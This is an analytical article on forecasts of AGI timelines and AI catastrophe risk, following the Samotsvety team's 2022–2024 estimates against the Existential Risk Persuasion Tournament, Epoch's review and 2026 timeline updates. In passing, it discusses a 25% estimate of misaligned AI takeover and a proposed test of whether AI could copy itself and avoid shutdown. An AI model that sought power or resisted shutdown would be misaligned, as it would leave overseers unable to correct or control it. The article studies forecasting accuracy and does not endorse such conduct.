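A commenter, EdoArad, noticed that the pooled probability of AGI rises roughly with the logarithm of the time since 2022. Each doubling of that time adds about 15 percentage points, so the probability is 30% after 8 years, 45% after 16 years and 60% after 32 years. Based on the mean forecasts, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it has not already, falls from about 6% in the late 2020s to 3% between 2030 and 2050, and to little more than 1% after that.

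The answers do not always fit together well. F1 gave 10% by 2028, 39% by 2030 and 50% by 2034, which puts 29 percentage points in 2029 and 2030 and 11 in the following four years. F1 may have had a reason to single out those two years, but the figures look more like two sets of answers that nobody compared. F1's answers show a milder form of the incoherence that Lifland saw in AI researchers' views, which was part of his reason for giving little weight to surveys of them.

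### Why the forecast moved

In September the team had given AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, or by late 2042, and 73% by 2100. The nearer forecast changed more than Samotsvety suggested in calling these figures "a bit lower" than the new ones, though the description is fair for 2100. The new forecast put the chance by 2042 at roughly 50%, and it reached about the old 2042 probability, 31%, by 2030. The change in pooling method explains little of this shift. The new headline figures are plain means, but the September method of trimming the extremes and pooling the odds would have given 30%, 64% and 82%.

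The team gave three reasons for the update. Members had spent more time working through the arguments, including how much to worry that they were hearing mainly one side. They had also used the latest AI systems extensively and seen others build new applications on them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, and Microsoft was discussing a further large investment in the company. Finally, most members had moved away from the outside view, which estimates probability from how often comparable things have happened, towards the inside view, which uses the details of the case. They now considered how AI would progress year by year, how likely a slowdown was, and whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without trouble over Taiwan, which would raise their estimate from 31% to about 37%.

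The third reason can explain a large change. Laplace's law of succession, which Sempere had used for nuclear war, is one outside view. The field of AI dates from 1956, so by the end of 2022 it had gone 67 years without producing AGI. The law gives about an 11% chance of AGI by 2030 and 29% by 2050, both less than half the team's new figures. Some members still gave such calculations substantial weight.

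The new definition probably contributed to the update, though the team did not list it among its reasons. The economic definition required AI to have already transformed the world, while the new one required only a single system capable of passing a test, which could exist years before companies reorganised themselves around it. A lag of several years matters much more to a forecast for 2042 than to one for 2100, and the 2042 forecast moved most. The size of this effect is unknown because no one answered under both definitions.

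The team's record on short-term questions also cannot show whether moving to the inside view was wise. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, suggested getting early feedback by forecasting AI developments a year ahead and using the results to decide how much to trust the team, and each of its members, on the longer question. Yagudin answered that he had recorded "a bunch of soft expectations" about the next generation of language models and encouraged others to do the same, but did not intend to share his on the forum. He had not yet written down detailed year-by-year expectations. Publishing such forecasts would have been the most direct way to connect the team's proven skill to its claims about AGI.

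### Sempere's doubts

On 23 January, the day before the forecasts came out, Sempere published an essay on why high estimates of existential risk from AI made him uneasy. He mainly criticized people who put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at around 80%. Several of his doubts also apply to the forecast he was about to co-publish, and he said it was unclear whether anyone could accurately predict developments across decades.

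Sempere distrusted long chains of reasoning built from imperfect concepts, and wrote that concepts "shift like sand under your feet" when one forecasts ten or thirty years ahead. He used the land value tax as an example. Because the supply of land is fixed, a tax on its value should not distort anyone's decisions, but someone has to estimate what the land would be worth without its owner's improvements, and that estimate can introduce inefficiency. Sempere suspected similar gaps in the argument for AI catastrophe. People had developed much of it before deep learning, the technique behind current systems, with quite different machines in mind, and he was unsure which of their worries still applied. He agreed that an arbitrarily capable AI would be very dangerous, but thought that the first systems to surpass humans might be dangerous only in limited ways, and that society might adapt to them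 as it had to electricity.

He therefore suggested that the team separately estimate how likely a model's concepts are to be sound and what the risk would be if they were not. Suppose a model gives a 40% risk. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that its concepts are sound, and puts the risk at 4% if they are not, the overall estimate is 22%.

His second worry was that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AGI is dangerous, while no comparable group had spent as long looking for arguments against. Someone who hears the case and thinks the risk is one in a million will usually go and do something else. Sempere quoted an internal Samotsvety discussion in which a member compared this to Christian apologetics, where believers have a prepared answer to every common objection because far more people work full-time on defending the faith than on attacking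 it. The member added that such a view can still be true. Sempere mentioned that other members offered counterarguments but did not say what they were.

The third worry was community pressure. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, a centre of AI safety work, often came to think the risk was higher. Sempere saw this as a warning sign because people are more receptive to new beliefs, true or not, when taken out of their usual surroundings. He based this partly on his experience of a rationality camp for young people, and later added that the camp had been trying to correct the problem since 2019.

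He himself estimated about a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI systems would become possible and affordable by 2070 (Carlsmith had given 65% to his similar first premise), and about a 10% chance of doom. He thought an estimate of 70% or more for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes was "probably just incorrect, insofar as a probability can be incorrect".

The 40% is hard to reconcile with the table, in which all eight forecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and therefore by 2070. The team listed Sempere among those who had joined the discussion or submitted forecasts, without saying which he did. If he was one of the eight, he must have thought an AI could pass the test well before anyone could affordably build systems that plan and seek power. That view is coherent, but the two sets of numbers, published a day apart, would give most readers quite different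 impressions of how soon to expect powerful AI.

The longest reply came from an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has argued for high AI risk for many years. He thought the selection effect was real but small, because after decades of debate anyone could look up the main arguments on both sides and judge them directly, and a thousandth argument matters less than a tenth. He thought the strongest incentive was to downplay the risk, since machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on AI risk and have good reason to call their own field safe. He also thought deep learning had made matters worse, because developers have little control over what goes on inside the systems they train. Sempere answered that MIRI paid people to communicate its views, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to rebut them. The MIRI employee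 pointed to a list he had written in 2018 of reasons to worry less, and warned Sempere against a position in which no argument for high risk could persuade him. Sempere said that experiments, proofs or very compelling arguments still would, but that weak or fuzzy arguments would persuade him much less.

A reader from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk this century at around 5%. This reader said they already discounted the estimates of better-informed people for reasons like Sempere's, so the essay gave little cause to lower that figure. A second reader asked why, given such uncertainty, so many people settled on 5% and hardly anyone on 0.1%.

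The MIRI employee was right that a one-sided supply of arguments matters less when readers can check them. But Sempere's first objection was that these arguments are unusually hard to check, and the employee answered that less well. Sempere's doubts are a better reason for wider uncertainty than for his 10%, since people reasoning with flawed concepts could also have missed some dangers entirely.

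### Epoch's use of the forecast

Epoch AI first published its review with Samotsvety's September figures, then replaced them with the January ones. The review covered five explicit models and five judgment-based forecasts. Besides Samotsvety's, the judgment-based sources were Metaculus, a 2022 survey of 738 machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, and the personal forecasts of Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy.

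To compare the sources, Epoch needed a full probability curve for each. David Atkinson, who was updating the review, fitted a gamma distribution to each of the eight Samotsvety forecasts and pooled them using the geometric mean of odds. The 50% year moved from 2041 to 2043, but the early and late ends of the forecast moved more. The pooled 10% year became 2024, earlier than any of the eight forecasters had given. The chance by 2100 rose from 81% to 89%, higher than six of the eight answers, and the 90% year fell from 2164 to 2104. One cause is that a gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, which F1 and F6 had expressly denied would happen. Epoch cautioned that its fitted curves would miss some of what forecasters believed.

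| Source | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 50% year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Weighted pool | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

Eight Epoch staff members each judged how likely each source was to be well calibrated on this problem. Epoch scaled their answers to add up to one and averaged them to get the weights. Samotsvety's weight ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and five of the eight ranked it first. Epoch said Samotsvety and Metaculus got high weights because its staff knew both and trusted them as forecasters. It asked readers to treat the weights as a rough guide to relative trustworthiness.

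The 0.40 thus measures Samotsvety's reputation among eight people who knew the team's work. Samotsvety called them colleagues, and Yagudin commented on the review before publication. The figure does not mean that the forecast has a 40% chance of being right. It also adds no evidence that success on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones, since Epoch's staff had little evidence besides that same success. Leaving out Samotsvety would lower the pooled chance of AGI by 2050 only from 57% to about 55%.

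The relative weight given to judgment and explicit models mattered far more. The five models combined gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2089, 44 years later than the judgment-based pool. Cotra's model, which estimates how much computation AGI would need by comparison with brains and evolution, gave 2052. Tom Davidson's model, a refined version of Laplace's law, gave a date after 2100.

The judgment-based sources that agreed on the earlier date had influenced one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for it. When Sevilla (2023) posted a summary of *Literature review of TAI timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Lizka wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were. A reader on the forum LessWrong described a "severe echo chamber effect", writing that Karnofsky and Cotra talked to each other a great deal and that Metaculus and Samotsvety had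 already taken Cotra's model into account. The reader therefore gave much more weight to outside views such as Davidson's.

The criticism is valid but limited. Cotra and Karnofsky both worked at Open Philanthropy, as did Carlsmith, whose report had shaped Samotsvety's discussions. Three forecasts that reach 50% between 2039 and 2043 are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if three separate teams had made them. But shared sources do not make a forecast too early, and Davidson's method avoids the echo chamber mainly because it ignores what AI systems could do by 2023.

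## Later forecasts and how the numbers have held up, 2023–2026

From June to October 2022, while Samotsvety's members were discussing Carlsmith's report, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a much larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part gave far lower estimates. The institute published the results in July 2023, and they are still the main challenge to Samotsvety's 25% chance of an AI takeover.

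### The persuasion tournament

Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts as they argued with teammates, and the organisers gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. Forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored in time to reward the people who made them, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and scored well if they got that right.

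The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median for AI causing extinction, or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, was 0.38%. The experts gave a figure about four times as high for catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

Neither question is about takeover. Several teams defended a low extinction figure by arguing that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands or in uncontacted tribes. That is a decent argument against extinction, but an AI could take power without going near those people. The catastrophe question is the closer match, and Samotsvety's figure is about twelve times the superforecasters' answer to it. As with the Metaculus estimate, takeovers that kill few people can't plausibly explain the whole difference.

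In a survey at the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Samotsvety's members had given it 32% by 2042, under a nearly identical economic definition from the FTX Foundation. When asked to assume AGI by 2070, superforecasters raised their chance of human extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%. On the same assumption, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, which is a broader outcome than extinction. Even allowing for that difference, most of the disagreement about catastrophe risk is over what happens after AGI arrives, rather than when it arrives.

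### Selection, time and effort

When the results appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader compared the 25% with the 2.13% and asked how far to trust Samotsvety's other AI forecasts. The respondent favored neither forecast, saying that the tournament had more people and some reward for accuracy, while Samotsvety's members had probably thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology, though this last part was a guess.

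Selection explains some of the gap. Samotsvety recruited partly through effective altruism, and in the tournament 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the five Samotsvety members with little previous involvement in effective altruism still put the chance of a takeover at 14%, more than six times the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe. Those five had also chosen to join the team, so they are not a representative sample of forecasters in general.

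Some participants blamed low effort. One, who said they were not a superforecaster although the organisers had apparently counted them as one, recalled that only about a third of the group joined the discussion. Another remembered a forecaster who answered that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. A few absurd answers probably wouldn't move the median much, but it would be less reliable if most of the group hardly looked at the subject. One superforecaster thought that many colleagues had dismissed recent AI progress as hype. The organisers had also spread participants' attention across 59 questions.

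The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic put in 80 hours. The sceptics' estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments they heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well.

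At least some superforecasters still put the risk at about one in a thousand after studying the subject for 80 hours. This doesn't show what the typical superforecaster would conclude after the same study, because the institute chose people who already disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had suggested the members of the worried group, so its forecasts are not independent support for Samotsvety's.

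The two sides hardly differed on whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. They differed far more on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the worried group. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

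Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

### Scoring the tournament's AI questions

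By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Three of the four AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

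| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off in all four cases. These results are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because the same burst of progress in language models lay behind all of them. Superforecasters also expected less change than experts did in green technology, but there they were closer to the truth. In 2024 machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters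 seem to have generally expected slow change, which made their AI forecasts less accurate.

The institute also looked for a link between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, but the correlations were all close to zero. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether short-term accuracy is a guide to whose forecast for 2100 to believe. It suggests that neither Samotsvety's tournament wins nor the superforecasters' title lends much support to their respective estimates of 25% and 0.38%.

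The finding is limited because, with only 38 questions, luck makes up a good part of each person's score, which would obscure a real link. The participants were also a select group, far more accurate than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions, and a link is harder to detect among people of similar skill. But individual participants did no better than a rule that continued the current trend, so it isn't clear how much skill the questions measured.

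The superforecasters' wrong forecasts about AI undermine their 13% estimate for AGI by 2070. Those errors cast much less doubt on their risk estimates, because the same forecasters put the chance of extinction at only 1% even if AGI came.

### Samotsvety's survey of October 2024

Samotsvety forecast AI risk again in October 2024, over a shorter horizon. It asked seven of its forecasters how likely each of sixteen kinds of catastrophe was to directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. They put AI at 10%, below war (23%), natural pandemics (22%) and "the unexpected" (21%). An event counts under every heading it fits, so a biological weapon that AI invents and an army uses in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war.

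Six people gave estimates for AI of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The average is 17%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 9.7%. Without the two lowest estimates, that figure would be 23%. The team kept all six. Dropping the highest and lowest, as it had in 2022, would have given 11%.

One forecaster's comment shows how to arrive at 40%. It gives a 40% chance of artificial superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year if it comes, and 20% if it doesn't:

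0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

Nearly a third of the total therefore comes from misuse of AI, or wars fought with it, in futures without superintelligence. The 70% also includes such wars, so this forecaster could accept all of those numbers and still think a takeover fairly unlikely.

Another forecaster wavered between 0.2% and 20% and suggested taking the geometric mean, 2%, which is one of the six published answers. That hundredfold range is wider than the fortyfold range between the group's lowest and highest answers. A pooled 10% is a reasonable number to plan with, but it implies more precision than the forecasters felt they had.

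The 10% doesn't update the 25%, since a takeover with few deaths would not count and a war between humans using AI weapons would.

### Where the numbers and the forecasters went

The earlier forecasts remained a point of comparison in Epoch's review, the forum reader's question about the tournament, and the 2024 survey, which referred readers of its AI estimate back to them. Forecasting records also served as a credential for new work. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* listed "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it. Its five authors included Lifland and Scott Alexander, whose blog post had made Samotsvety famous.

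Sempere went on to Sentinel, a project that tries to spot and prevent catastrophes early, and the October 2024 survey was done partly for Sentinel. Lifland now works on timelines at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The scenario's title gives the year its authors thought most likely, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2031 when the scenario came out, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, then 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median moved about a year and a half earlier. On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately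 slowed down. Their probabilities that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

Lifland has one of the best short-term forecasting records. His date for AGI moved four years later during 2025 and then, almost certainly, more than four years earlier during 2026. Good forecasters should change their minds on new evidence. But even the most aggressive version of the group's model, then less than three months old, had assigned a probability under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report.

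### The position in December 2026

Since 2023 AI has advanced faster than nearly everyone forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most people's, but AI reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd chose which forecasts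 to compare, including some of his own, but the institute also found that AI had progressed faster than forecast when it checked the 2022 tournament.

Todd also notes that AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment. AGI in the economic sense Samotsvety used in 2022 has therefore not arrived.

The Turing-test definition of 2023 is harder to apply. It requires only that a system exist that *could* pass, so AGI could arrive without anyone holding the test. Systems that solve open research problems in mathematics should have little trouble matching the knowledge of the test's human participants, but determined judges might still be able to pick out the machine. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the definition has already been met when it is read "in spirit", as the team instructed.

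On average, the eight forecasters gave AGI a 10% chance by 2026 and 31% by 2030. If it has not arrived by the end of this year, those figures imply about a 23% chance that it will by 2030. These forecasts were bold in January 2023. They now look cautious beside the AI Futures Project's, and even some critics of that group expect fast progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that others were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR had measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which leaves open whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon master everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that can only be gathered from the outside world. That is a sound objection to the 2027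 date, though a delay of two or three years would still put AGI well before Samotsvety's date of 2041.

Estimates of risk have moved much less. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a standing panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and a 2% chance if AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030. The first condition requires much faster progress than the one behind Samotsvety's 38%, which was AGI at any time before 2070, yet the experts' estimate is about a quarter as high. Part of the difference is again that the panel's question excludes a takeover with few deaths.

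The panel's superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, slightly more than the experts' 62%. Like Carlsmith, they expected serious accidents but thought the worst outcomes unlikely.

Almost none of Samotsvety's AI forecasts can be scored yet.

| Forecast | Made in | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2026, Turing-test definition: 10% | January 2023 | End of 2026, if someone rules on the definition |
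| AGI by 2030, same definition: 31% | January 2023 | 2030 |
| AI kills over a million people in one year: 10% | October 2024 | 2034, or sooner if it happens |
| AGI within 20 years, economic definition: 32% | September 2022 | 2042, or sooner if it happens |
| Misaligned AI takeover: 25% | September 2022 | 2100, or sooner if it happens |

The first will provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. If AGI has not arrived by the end of the year, that outcome will favour a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance over one who gave it 10% by a factor of only 1.1.

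The 2030 forecast is a better test because the tournament asked a similar question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If AGI has clearly arrived by then, the result will favour Samotsvety's 31% over the superforecasters' 1% by about 31 to 1. If it has not, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.4 to 1.
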